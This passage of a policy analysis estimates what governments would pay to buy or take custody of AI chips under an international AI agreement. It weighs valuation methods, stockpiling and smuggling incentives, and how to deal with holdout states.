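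Firm deadlines are hard to enforce fairly when substitutes arrive late. If the FCC had refused every extension in May 2026, it would have punished carriers that were waiting for equipment they had already ordered, but granting every extension would have shown carriers that the date did not matter. The commission asked for evidence that the delay was not the carrier's fault, and in March it turned down two requests that lacked it. This is a sensible compromise, but the buyer needs enough staff to check carriers' explanations.

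| Term | Incentive or risk it reduces | What it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date in the past | Buying stock after the announcement | Records that date each purchase | US carriers had no reason to buy more, but Congress moved the date once |
| Cap on quantity | Adding stock above the cap | Figures from before holders knew of the program | Good: waste rose at Russian plants after the limits went |
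| Cap on price | Buying new units to sell | A price that covers old stock but not new | American gun buybacks left little profit but collected few guns |
| Payment by condition or age | Collecting junk to sell | Skilled assessors and a suitable measure | Promising in New Zealand; Germany's measure favoured closing newer plants |
| Offer that falls over time | Waiting for a higher price | A fixed schedule and a stable value in use | Mixed: Germany's ceiling fell, but owners often bid up to it |
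| Promise to early sellers | Waiting for a higher price | Open prices, including aid and equipment | Very little: 42 payments in New Zealand |
| Deadline, then compulsory surrender | Keeping stock or waiting | Jurisdiction, and records of who has what | Good in Germany and for New Zealand's recorded guns |
| Safe substitutes | Refusing because of real use; restocking | Substitutes that suit the holder and arrive on time | They worked for many reactors and carriers, often late |
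| Ban on new acquisition | Adding stock or restocking | Control over buyers or suppliers | Plausible in Australia and New Zealand, but nobody has counted evasion |
| Payment in stages on delivery | Broken promises and imaginary stock | Inspectors with access | Few improper payments to US carriers, but some gaps in proof of disposal |

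## What a government would pay for AI chips

No government runs a buyback of AI chips, so nobody has tried these terms on chip owners. A few researchers have suggested paying owners, but none has named a price. Resale prices for used chips do allow a rough estimate of what owners would accept.

### The proposals so far

The fullest suggestion is a short passage in an appendix to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. They write that a government could buy chips and install them in a monitored facility, or the owner could keep the chips but house them there, perhaps encouraged by subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

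Scher and colleagues rate these payments as very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, but give them no role at 10,000 or more. A data center with over 10,000 chips is easy to find and can usually stay where it is, so inspectors would go there on the first day. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move, and the authorities might need two years to find the smallest. Most of the money would therefore go to the owners of clusters that are individually the least dangerous but the easiest to hide. These clusters still pose some danger, since by the same calculations 100 H100s would reach the limit on training in about 117 days.

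A similar draft treaty appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. The treaty's notes add that small owners whose chips were moved to a larger data center would keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and startups that move their chips into large data centers. They also suggest offering these owners cheap shared computing to replace their own chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, would instead limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards remote access. A government would not have to buy back chips that small buyers only rented, but this approach doesn't address the chips they already own.

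The rest of the literature hardly covers payment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. The tables have rows for satellite surveillance, kill switches and interviews with researchers, but none for paying chip owners. Only the agreement by Scher and colleagues is marked as moving chips into monitored facilities.

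Gaming chips would probably stay outside any such program, although the best of them are nearly as good for AI as data center chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that recalling the ones already in people's homes would be impractical.

None of these works contains a price, a method for setting one or a budget. Even the suggestion that broken chips would be cheap is uncertain. If a repair shop can fix an H100 for $5,000 and sell it for $20,000, it will pay up to $15,000 for the broken chip, and the government would have to outbid it.

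### Who owns the chips

The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

Large cloud companies own most of the chips that Epoch AI traced. They rent some to customers and use others for their own products. Several also design their own chips, which may work only with the owner's software. The valuation firm Kroll doubts in *Valuing AI Servers* that such chips have a resale market. Without one, a government buying them would have no market price to consult and would have to use the seller's accounts to estimate what the chips earn.

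Some smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, have borrowed billions of dollars against their chips. The lender has a claim on each chip and can block a sale. Suppose a company owes $18,000 on a chip and the government offers $16,000. Selling would leave the company with no chip and $2,000 of debt, so it will refuse even if the chip is worth only $15,000 to it. A lender that expects the company to fail might accept less than it is owed, but the government would have to negotiate with both the lender and the company.

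Universities own much smaller clusters. According to MIRI, a well-funded university lab has about 16 H100-equivalents. A lab earns no rent from its chips, so its reservation price depends on the value of its research and the cost of doing the same work elsewhere. It may also have bought the chips with a grant that restricts their sale.

States may have chips in military data centers, and Barnett warns that they may refuse to let anyone track those chips. Market prices are a poor guide to what such a state would accept for them. Like South Africa with its uranium, it might refuse any plausible sum.

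Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. Black-market prices can change quickly. In June 2026, the price of five-year-old servers with A100s, the model before the H100, tripled to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling (James 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). Most such servers hold eight chips, so that would be about $10,000 a chip. A government that had based its offer on earlier prices would have offered about a third of what the holders could get from other buyers.

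### Five ways to price a used chip

A government could repay what the owner paid. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,250 each. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) reports that single cards without a server were listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. *The market behind AI hardware*, the website of the hardware marketplace Stoa, shows an eight-chip server at $243,400, or about $30,400 a chip, but labels the price as illustrative. Repaying the original price is simple if the owner has kept the invoice, but the government would overpay for most old chips and may underpay for scarce ones.

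Book value is the purchase price minus depreciation, which is usually charged in equal yearly amounts over the equipment's expected life. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave have used six years and Meta five, according to Introl's *GPU Depreciation Strategies*. A three-year-old H100 that cost $31,250 would therefore have a book value of about $15,600 at Google, $12,500 at Meta, and zero at a company that used a three-year schedule.

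Book value has also been a poor guide to what chips sell for. The data firm Silicon Data found in September 2026 that used H100s and A100s were worth far more than three-year or five-year depreciation schedules implied. It put the resale value of the newer B200 at 158% of its launch price, according to 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026). Owners would decline an offer of book value for chips they can still sell or rent out for more. An A100 bought in 2020 has no book value left even on a six-year schedule, but Stoa shows the larger version of that chip at $9,490, and CoreWeave has signed contracts to rent out its A100s into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

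Resale prices are better evidence of what a voluntary seller would accept, but few completed sales are public. IntuitionLabs, for example, notes that its H100 price range comes from suppliers' quotes and brokers' data rather than completed sales. Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Harrison's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, a blog post for a company that resells used equipment, gives a range of $15,000 to $20,000. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its original value, which would be about $25,000 for a chip that was worth $31,250 new. About $20,000 seems a reasonable middle figure, but it could easily be off by $5,000 in either direction.

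An owner who rents out chips will care more about future income. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals from smaller cloud companies was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples, so the gap does not measure how far customers bargain prices down. Completed rentals are still the better basis for valuing a chip, because they reflect what customers actually paid.

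Finally, a government could pay for the computing the owner would lose. At $3.53 an hour, replacing a chip that a university uses 30% of the time would cost about $9,300 in the first year. Over four years, with rents falling by a quarter each year and future costs discounted at 15%, the total is about $19,000, close to the chip's resale price. For an owner who uses the chip 70% of the time, it is about $44,300, far more than buying the chip would cost. Some providers charge more, such as Amazon, whose prepaid blocks of H100 time cost $5.97 an hour in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

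A government that already had the chips in a monitored facility could supply those hours itself for little more than the running costs. Remote access is therefore a cheap addition to the offer only if the government owns suitable chips, because renting them is expensive.

### What one H100 is worth

For highly enriched uranium, the cost of enrichment gives a commercial value that hardly depends on who has it. The value of a chip to its owner depends on how busy it is and on what customers will pay in later years:

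value = sum over each remaining year of (rental income − running cost) / (1 + discount rate)^year

Suppose a cloud company has a three-year-old H100 at the end of 2026 and rents it out 70% of the time at $2.74 an hour. That is 6,132 hours a year, so the company earns about $16,800 from the chip in the first year.

The chip itself draws 700 watts. Doubling this to allow for cooling and the rest of the server gives 1.4 kilowatts, or about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $1,000. If space, staff and repairs cost another $3,000, running the chip costs about $4,000 a year.

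The chip has four years left of a seven-year working life, after which it is worth nothing. Microsoft's cloud business retired several older models after seven to nine years, according to Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation*. Rents fall by 25% a year as newer chips do the same work more cheaply. The owner discounts future income at 15% a year, a high rate, because those rents are uncertain.

| Year | Rental income | Minus running cost | Value today |
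|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,800 | $12,800 | $11,130 |
| 2 | $12,600 | $8,600 | $6,500 |
| 3 | $9,450 | $5,450 | $3,580 |
| 4 | $7,090 | $3,090 | $1,770 |
| Total | | | about $23,000 |

This includes the chip's share of its server, because nobody can rent out a bare chip. The total is a little above the $20,000 resale estimate, so this owner would rather keep the chip than sell it at that price.

The assumptions about electricity and discounting matter much less than those about rents and how busy the chip is:

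| Change to the example | Value of the chip |
|---|---|
| Rents stay at $2.74 | $36,500 |
| Rents fall by 40% a year | $17,100 |
| The owner gets the advertised rate of $3.53 at first | $32,900 |
| Customers rent the chip only half the time | $13,200 |
| The chip lasts six more years instead of four | $23,600 |
| The discount rate is 10% | $25,000 |

Two extra years of life add only $600 to the chip's value today because by then the rent barely covers the running cost. Selling the chip for $5,000 after four years would add more, about $2,900.

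An owner whose H100 is idle half the time should prefer selling it for $20,000 to keeping it for an income worth $13,200. An owner who is confident that rents will stay high might refuse $35,000. A single price for identical H100s would therefore be generous to some owners and too low for others.

The date of the valuation also matters. Rents on one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. With a starting rent of $1.70, the same method gives a value of about $9,900. If a government had set its price list in October 2025 and opened its program a year later, it would have offered less than half of what the chip was worth to this owner.

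A new agreement could also change the rents the government uses to calculate its price. If the agreement banned large training runs, some owners would lose their best customers and their chips would be worth less. New Zealand's police avoided a similar problem by valuing guns at their prices before the ban. Doing the same for chips would compensate owners for the loss that the government's own policy caused, while using prices from after the ban would save money but give owners good reason to feel cheated.

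### The cost of buying them all

At $23,000 per H100, a government would pay $368,000 for a university's 16 chips and $230 million for the 10,000 in a large data center. Smugglers may have taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s to China. Buying those at the same price would cost between $2.3 billion and $23 billion, if their holders came forward and the government was willing to pay them.

At $23,000 each, all 20.2 million advanced chips would cost about $465 billion, nearly 40 times the $12 billion that Russia expected for 500 tonnes of uranium from its warheads. This estimate is very rough, because most of those chips are not H100s and the stock is still growing. Stoa's illustrative prices range from $9,490 for an A100 to $67,400 for one of Nvidia's newer chips. An average price of $10,000 would give a total of about $200 billion, and an average of $40,000 about $800 billion.

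The industry's accounts suggest that the order of magnitude is right. Blockworks reports that AI computing companies recorded $21 billion of depreciation in the first quarter of 2026. If they spread the cost of their equipment over six years, that equipment cost about $500 billion when new.

No one has proposed buying the whole stock. Buying only the 3.36 million chips outside China that Epoch AI could not trace to a large company would cost governments about $77 billion, at $23,000 each. The program that Scher and colleagues describe would probably cost less, because some of these chips are in large data centers and could stay there. A more precise estimate would require a count of the chips in clusters of 16 to 1,000, and none has been published.

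### Why custody costs less

Under custody, the owner keeps the chip but has to run it in a monitored facility. Because the owner still receives the rent, the government has to pay only for moving and monitoring the chip, plus any incentive it offers.

Suppose moving a small cluster into a monitored data center costs $1,000 a chip. The chips are out of use for three weeks, which costs the owner about another $1,000 a chip in lost rent. Monitoring costs $500 a chip each year, and the government also pays half of the electricity bill, about another $500 a chip each year. Covering all of this for four years would cost the government about $6,000 a chip, roughly a quarter of the purchase price.

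Monitoring a large data center would cost far less per chip, since the chips can stay where they are and the government doesn't have to pay the owner to comply with the law. If inspectors and equipment for a site with 10,000 chips cost $2 million a year, the government would spend $800 a chip over four years. These figures are guesses, since no one has run such a program, but monitoring the site would have to cost almost 30 times as much to match the cost of buying its chips.

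| Quantity | Purchase at $23,000 a chip | Four years of custody | Custody as a share of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips, moved | $368,000 | $96,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 chips, monitored where they are | $230 million | $8 million | 3% |
| 20.2 million chips | $465 billion | $34 billion | 7% |

The last row assumes that all 3.36 million chips with smaller or unknown owners would have to move, and that the rest would stay where they are. Unlike a purchase, custody has to continue as long as the chips are dangerous, so the government would keep paying after the fourth year. But it would have to monitor chips it had bought too, unless it destroyed them.

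This advantage depends on the chips continuing to earn money. Suppose the rules prohibit the most profitable work and the rent falls by 30%. The H100's value to its owner would drop from $23,000 to about $12,700. If the government compensated the owner for that $10,300 loss, custody of a chip in a small cluster would cost $16,300, or 71% of the purchase price. The draft agreement also requires owners to shut down chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Full compensation for a chip that can no longer run would cost as much as buying it.

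Owners of older chips might lose little, because the draft would still allow them to run existing AI models. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keeps older chips useful. Companies that bought the newest chips to train larger models would lose much more. The draft does not settle whether they would be compensated, which is a legal and political question.

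A government can also recover some of a chip's purchase price by renting the chip out. In principle it could recover the full price, as the United States planned to do by selling Russian uranium as reactor fuel. But a government agency would probably find fewer customers than a cloud company. If it rented the chip out only half the time, the income would be worth $13,200, so it would lose $9,800 on a $23,000 purchase. On 10,000 chips, the loss would be $98 million, still about 12 times the cost of monitoring them where they are.

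Buying the chips makes more sense for a small cluster that would otherwise cost $6,000 a chip to move and monitor. If a university rarely uses its chips and would sell them for $15,000 each, a government that could earn rental income worth $13,200 on each would lose only $1,800 a chip. It would still have to pay to move and monitor them, but not to subsidise the university's electricity or compensate it for lost time. Buying the chips would therefore cost about the same as leaving them in the university's ownership, and the university could spend the proceeds on remote access.

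## Stockpiling and holdouts in a paid AI chip purchase

The cost of buying chips or taking custody of them depends on how many there are, and owners who heard about the program could change that number by buying more chips, hiding some or delaying sales. Most holders of nuclear material could only hide it or delay selling it.

### A promised price as a resale guarantee

The objection that paying for chips would encourage stockpiling assumes that owners expect to be paid. Kazakhstan had its uranium long before anyone thought of buying it, so it didn't accumulate the material for a sale. Chip owners also have little reason to expect payment yet, but the United States and China would probably need months or years to negotiate an agreement, and owners following the talks closely would have time to stockpile.

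The payment must also rise with the amount held. A price per chip does this, whereas Iran's sanctions relief did not depend on how much uranium it shipped out.

The next premise is that the payment covers the cost of another unit, minus what that unit is worth in use. Stored uranium earns nothing while the holder waits for a buyer, but a chip can earn back much of its cost in that time. The cloud company for which a three-year-old H100 is worth about $23,000 would not buy another at Stoa's illustrative price of $25,860. If it did, after a year it would have earned $12,800 and would own a chip worth about $13,650.

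Now suppose the government announces that it will pay $23,000 for any H100 next year. This is in effect a resale guarantee, and it adds $9,350 to what the company will have at the end of the year, or about $8,130 in today's money. The company should buy the chip if it thinks the chance of being paid is above 35%. The guarantee encourages buying because the government's price stays the same while the chip loses value. A promise of $13,650 would add nothing, so the company would not buy.

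For the newest chips, a guarantee might make little difference at present, because companies want as many as they can get and would buy them without one. In late November 2026 Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, a B200 rented out 70% of the time brings in about $58,000 a year before running costs, which is more than Stoa's illustrative price of $43,860 for the chip.

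But the agreement that created the payment would probably also ban large training runs, which would lower chip rents. Some chip purchases would then make sense only because of the payment. A guaranteed price would also make it less risky to build a new chip factory. Officials in the 1970s had a similar fear that Baltimore's gun buyback would encourage gun manufacturers.

The last premise, that holders can still acquire units that qualify, is true of AI chips, though it was false for Kazakhstan and most research reactors. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, which together had as much computing power as 2 million H100s.

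Because of this rapid growth, a cut-off date in the past would exclude much of the computing power from payment. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the past year have 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of all the computing power ever sold. A cut-off date one year before the announcement would leave the owners of that 60% unpaid, and a date six months before would leave out 37%. The excluded chips would also be the most powerful. The government would have to make owners register every chip and use the date only to decide which ones it pays for.

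Some evidence suggests that chip buyers act ahead of a restriction. Before the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million of them for over $16 billion. IFP's *The H20 Problem* calculates that these orders would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s. The companies also had immediate uses for the chips, so it is unclear how much of this was stockpiling. Nobody had offered to buy the chips back, so any stockpiling would have been in anticipation of a restriction. If a purchase were announced, buyers could stockpile both because they feared a restriction and because they expected to be paid for their chips.

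### Sellers who buy newer chips

An owner who sells old chips can spend the money on better ones. Suppose a company sells 100 H100s to the government at $23,000 each. The $2.3 million would buy 52 B200s at Stoa's price. Epoch AI's conversion figures imply that a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the government's payment would leave the company with the equivalent of roughly 130 H100s, or 30% more computing power than it sold. The company gains computing power as long as a B200 costs less than about $58,000, including its share of the server.

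Research reactors could not do this easily, because they had to get fresh HEU from the same governments that were collecting it. Governments could impose a similar limit on chips. As MIRI points out, American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced ones. If these companies were allowed to deliver only to monitored facilities, sellers could replace their chips without adding to the unmonitored stock.

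China is the most likely exception, since it has its own chip industry. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory chips. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China therefore couldn't quickly replace a large number of chips it gave up, although it might be able to in the 2030s.

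Controlling new production matters more than buying old chips. If a government bought a million H100s while the factories kept selling to anyone who could pay, the purchase would offset about six weeks of Broadcom's TPU shipments.

### Paying for smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Buying 660,000 at $23,000 each would cost about $15 billion.

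The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by how much each one sells. The methods give reassuringly similar medians of 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesses about what investigators miss. The share of smuggling that comes to light could be from 10% to 80%.

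Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference.

Prices have changed even faster than quantities. In 2024 around 140,000 chips were smuggled, and they cost little more than legal ones, according to Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). By June 2026 a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost more than twice the 4 million yuan it had cost six months earlier, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). In November dealers were asking as much as $3.4 million for one, five to six times the American price, according to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

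That gap makes a price cap almost useless. A Chinese company with a B300 server could sell it for up to $3.4 million, while a smuggler can get another for about $600,000 plus the cost and risk of moving it. Any offer high enough to attract the company would also pay for more smuggling, since $3.4 million would buy five more servers at American prices.

Refusing to pay also has a drawback, because it gives the holders no reason to reveal what they have. The United States currently relies on prosecution. In March 2026 it announced the arrest of Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China. He has pleaded not guilty. In another case, the government is seeking to confiscate 50 H200s (Fortune, 2026). Arrests may deter smugglers, but 50 chips is less than one in 10,000 of those Epoch AI estimates are already in China.

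Grunewald and Fist suggest rewarding informants out of the penalties that smugglers pay, which would increase smugglers' risk without paying anyone for a chip. They note that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were probably more than double the annual budget for enforcing American export controls, so enforcement could improve a lot. But American investigators can do little inside China, where selling these chips is not illegal, according to Epoch AI.

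The best offer to Chinese companies with smuggled chips is probably an amnesty without cash. A company that registered its chips and moved them to a monitored facility could keep using them, and neither government would punish it. That permission is worth a lot if the chips earn rent. New Zealand offered unlicensed gun owners harsher terms, since they had to give up their guns, and some still came forward.

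An amnesty still helps smugglers somewhat, because customers will pay more for a chip they expect to be able to register later. The two governments should therefore limit the amnesty to chips that left the factory before a past date, which they could check against the manufacturer's serial numbers. Those numbers wouldn't show when a chip reached China, so smugglers could still profit by bringing in older chips that were legally in other countries.

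### When an owner would rather wait

Chips lose value as they age, which should encourage owners to sell early. But they also earn money while the owner waits. At the 15% discount rate in the H100 example, an owner is indifferent between selling now and selling in a year when:

later offer = 1.15 × today's offer − income from a year's use

If the government offers $23,000 for a chip today and the chip earns $12,800 over the year, the owner does equally well by selling now or by selling at the end of the year for $13,650, which is 41% less than today's offer. The owner should wait if the later offer will be higher than that.

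An offer that stays the same therefore gives the owner a strong reason to wait. Chips wear out, unlike Kharkiv's uranium, but they also earn rent, which the uranium did not. If $23,000 were always available, the owner should rent out the chip for three more years and then sell it. The fourth year is the first in which the chip's income, $3,090, would be less than a year's interest on the sale price, $3,450. The government would then pay $23,000 for a chip that was worth about $2,700 to its owner.

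Now suppose the law bans the use of chips outside licensed facilities, and the owner obeys but leaves the chip where it is. The chip earns nothing, so the owner should wait only for a later offer above $26,450.

| Situation | Income from waiting a year | Later offer that matches $23,000 today |
|---|---|---|
| Use allowed, rent of $3.53 an hour | $17,650 | $8,800 |
| Use allowed, rent of $2.74 an hour | $12,800 | $13,650 |
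| Use restricted, rent 30% lower | $7,760 | $18,690 |
| Unlicensed use banned | $0 | $26,450 |

The ban can matter more than the price. An offer of $23,000 is enough to get an owner to sell today if the ban is in place. Without it, an owner who expected an offer of $26,450 next year would not sell today for less than about $34,100, so the government would have to raise its offer by 48%.

A ban on unlicensed use also gives owners more to lose by missing a final offer. Without a ban, an owner who misses the offer loses little, because the chip can still be used and is worth about $23,000. With one, the owner has to move the chip to a licensed facility or leave it idle. A government could exploit this by imposing the ban first and then offering very little, but owners would see that as confiscation and would be more likely to hide their chips.

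The ban has no such effect on owners who expect to get away with breaking it. A cluster of 50 chips running in secret still earns money, and the authorities might need two years to find it. They would have to inspect enough sites, and punish violations heavily enough, to make secret use less attractive than selling.

Owners may also wait because they expect chips to become scarcer. In September 2026, rent for the four-year-old H100 rose 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips had turned to the older one. Rents are volatile, but an owner who expected them to stay at the $2.74 in the example would refuse $23,000 even if no later offer came.

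A purchase program could itself make chips scarce. When German coal plants closed, the remaining ones became more valuable, and the same would happen to chips if a government bought some and destroyed them. The government could avoid this by renting out its purchased chips for permitted uses, which would give other owners less reason to delay selling.

### Companies can be compelled, but states cannot

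A government can order a company to register, move or sell its chips by a deadline. A company that refused could sue for more compensation, but it could not keep an unmonitored data center for long. The offer mainly needs to be fair enough that owners of small clusters come forward.

A company can ship its chips abroad before the deadline. This is a serious risk when a server worth $600,000 in the United States sells for several times as much in China. The government would need working export controls before it announced a compulsory purchase. Uranium holders had fewer opportunities to divert their stock this way, and Kazakhstan did not want to.

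No government can compel another state in the same way, and a state gains more from keeping its chips as others give theirs up. Suppose a country has 200,000 of the world's 20 million chips, and so 1% of the computing power available for large training runs. Once every other country has put its chips under inspection, that country has all the computing power that anyone can still use freely. Its reservation price therefore rises, even though its chips have not changed. By contrast, the Kharkiv institute's uranium did not become more useful when Latvia gave up its own.

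How long the others would stay ahead is uncertain. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

The last country to join also has more bargaining power with the buyers. Suppose a complete agreement is worth $500 billion to its members, but only $100 billion if one country stays out. If that country has 200,000 chips, it could ask for nearly $400 billion to join, or about $2 million a chip. That is almost 90 times the $23,000 that an H100 is worth to a cloud company. Several countries might therefore wait to join, as with the ten institutes in the earlier example.

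A holdout is a much worse problem for an AI chip purchase than the last few sites were for HEU removal. Removing uranium from Latvia was useful even while Belarus kept its own, but an AI agreement that binds everyone except one capable country might achieve very little.

The United States and China are special cases because neither could buy out the other. Each would be both a buyer and a holder of chips, and the main thing each could offer is to restrict its own AI development. Cash would hardly matter between them, though it might help persuade a smaller country.

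### Access for members and pressure on others

MIRI proposes to deal with holdout states by offering benefits to members and imposing restrictions on countries that stay out. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Countries outside the coalition would get no new AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and members could refuse to import their AI services. If a country still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

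Access to computing power is also a cheap incentive to offer. Renting 1,000 H100s at the earlier rate would cost a country $16.8 million a year, while a coalition with idle chips could supply the same computing power for about $4 million in running costs. The coalition could also cut off the supply if the country broke the rules, as the United States and its partners did with oil shipments to North Korea.

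In the notes to a similar draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* explains that joining would also let members make and own chips without other states acting against them. This benefit is the removal of a threat. It costs the coalition nothing if the threat works, but a country that joins only out of fear has a strong reason to hide some chips first.

Sanctions hurt North Korea and Iran, but North Korea got its bomb anyway, and inspectors no longer know where Iran's enriched uranium is. MIRI cites both as good examples of how the world can respond to countries that seek dangerous technology, but they are not very encouraging, since they show that pressure can hurt the holder of a dangerous stock without persuading it to give the stock up.

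The stronger part of the reply is that chips wear out. A country cut off from new supplies would lose its stock over time, whereas North Korea's plutonium will remain usable for a very long time. If a country's chips lasted seven years and were evenly spread in age, it would lose about a seventh of them each year. MIRI concedes that research in such a country could let it do more with fewer chips, but thinks the country would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage this way.

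A second proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), describes Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The two governments would move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both could inspect, but would let companies keep developing AI there up to an agreed limit. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth they create, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

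The plan assumes China would agree because it was falling behind and a deal would prevent it from losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response, questions this. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, from batteries to industrial robots. A confident China might not think it needed an intrusive agreement to avoid losing.

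One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind usually does. That is plausible, but China would then be the holdout. A deal needs both governments to want it at the same time, which is most likely when neither is sure who is winning or when both are frightened of the technology.

The critical response also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. Each country could destroy the other's computing capacity, yet their leaders would have to settle disagreements about what to ban by bargaining. The reply says that the plan would still be better than the present situation and invites suggestions for a better procedure. This does not really answer the objection as it applies to holdouts, because a government that cannot tell how the other side will use its power under an agreement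 will ask for more before joining, as Ukraine did when it doubted American promises.

The people who wrote the plan put the chance that anything like it will happen at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about it.

### Chips hidden before a deal

A government that expects an agreement can hide chips before anyone counts them. Its aim is to keep the chips, so offering a higher price for declared ones may not help. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in very large data centers and sales records would lead to many of the others. The remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000.

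This estimate may be optimistic for the present. Epoch AI's median figure for chips smuggled to China through 2025 is 3% of the world's computing power, so investigators would have to find at least half of them. But these chips are quickly becoming a smaller share of the total. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, the smuggled share falls from 3% to 1.2%, unless smuggling grows as well.

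The more important disagreement is about how dangerous the hidden chips would be. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project calculates a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits the size of a single training run, and 300,000 H100s could reach that limit in about an hour. The figures are compatible, since the limit is deliberately cautious and a training run of that size would not produce superintelligence. But they suggest very different prices for the last chips. The buyers can refuse an extravagant demand if 1.5% is safe for a decade, but otherwise they need nearly every chip and the last holders can ask almost any price.

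Rodriguez and Cox also report the argument that a secret project could not keep pace with the open ones. This is reassuring under Plan A, where the monitored companies keep making progress, but much less so under the MIRI draft, which stops them. A secret project could then eventually get ahead just by continuing to make progress, so a complete halt gives a state more to gain from hiding chips.

A kilogram of highly enriched uranium remains about equally dangerous over time, but a hidden H100 becomes more dangerous if researchers find ways to train powerful AI with less computing power. Governments should then be willing to pay more to remove it, even though its market value falls as newer chips appear. A state that keeps its chips for five years might therefore get a higher price for hardware that no cloud company would want.

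### Which contract terms still work

Control over new production is the most useful term of a chip purchase. It depends on only a few companies, while New Zealand had to watch thousands of gun owners. It should start before any purchase, and preferably before governments begin to discuss prices in public.

An offer that falls over time suits chips better than uranium because it can track the value chips normally lose. In the H100 example, next year's offer should be no more than $13,650 if owners can still use the chips. But a fixed schedule would soon be wrong, because rents can rise by a fifth in a month. The government could instead tie the offer to an index of completed rentals, as Frontier Economics recommended linking Germany's coal payments to power prices. Owners who expected rents to rise would then risk less by waiting, so a ban on unlicensed use would still be necessary.

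For universities and small companies, remote access is a convincing safe substitute, and unlike Kharkiv's proposed reactor, it needs no new building on site. It will not satisfy a military that wants to keep its work secret or a company that needs to train models above the limit.

Payment on delivery should work well, because inspectors can check a chip's serial number and run the chip before the buyer pays. The buyer should pay by measured computing power, because a flat price per chip would bring in old A100s while owners kept their B300s. Broken chips need a separate, low price, for the same reason that New Zealand paid less for damaged guns.

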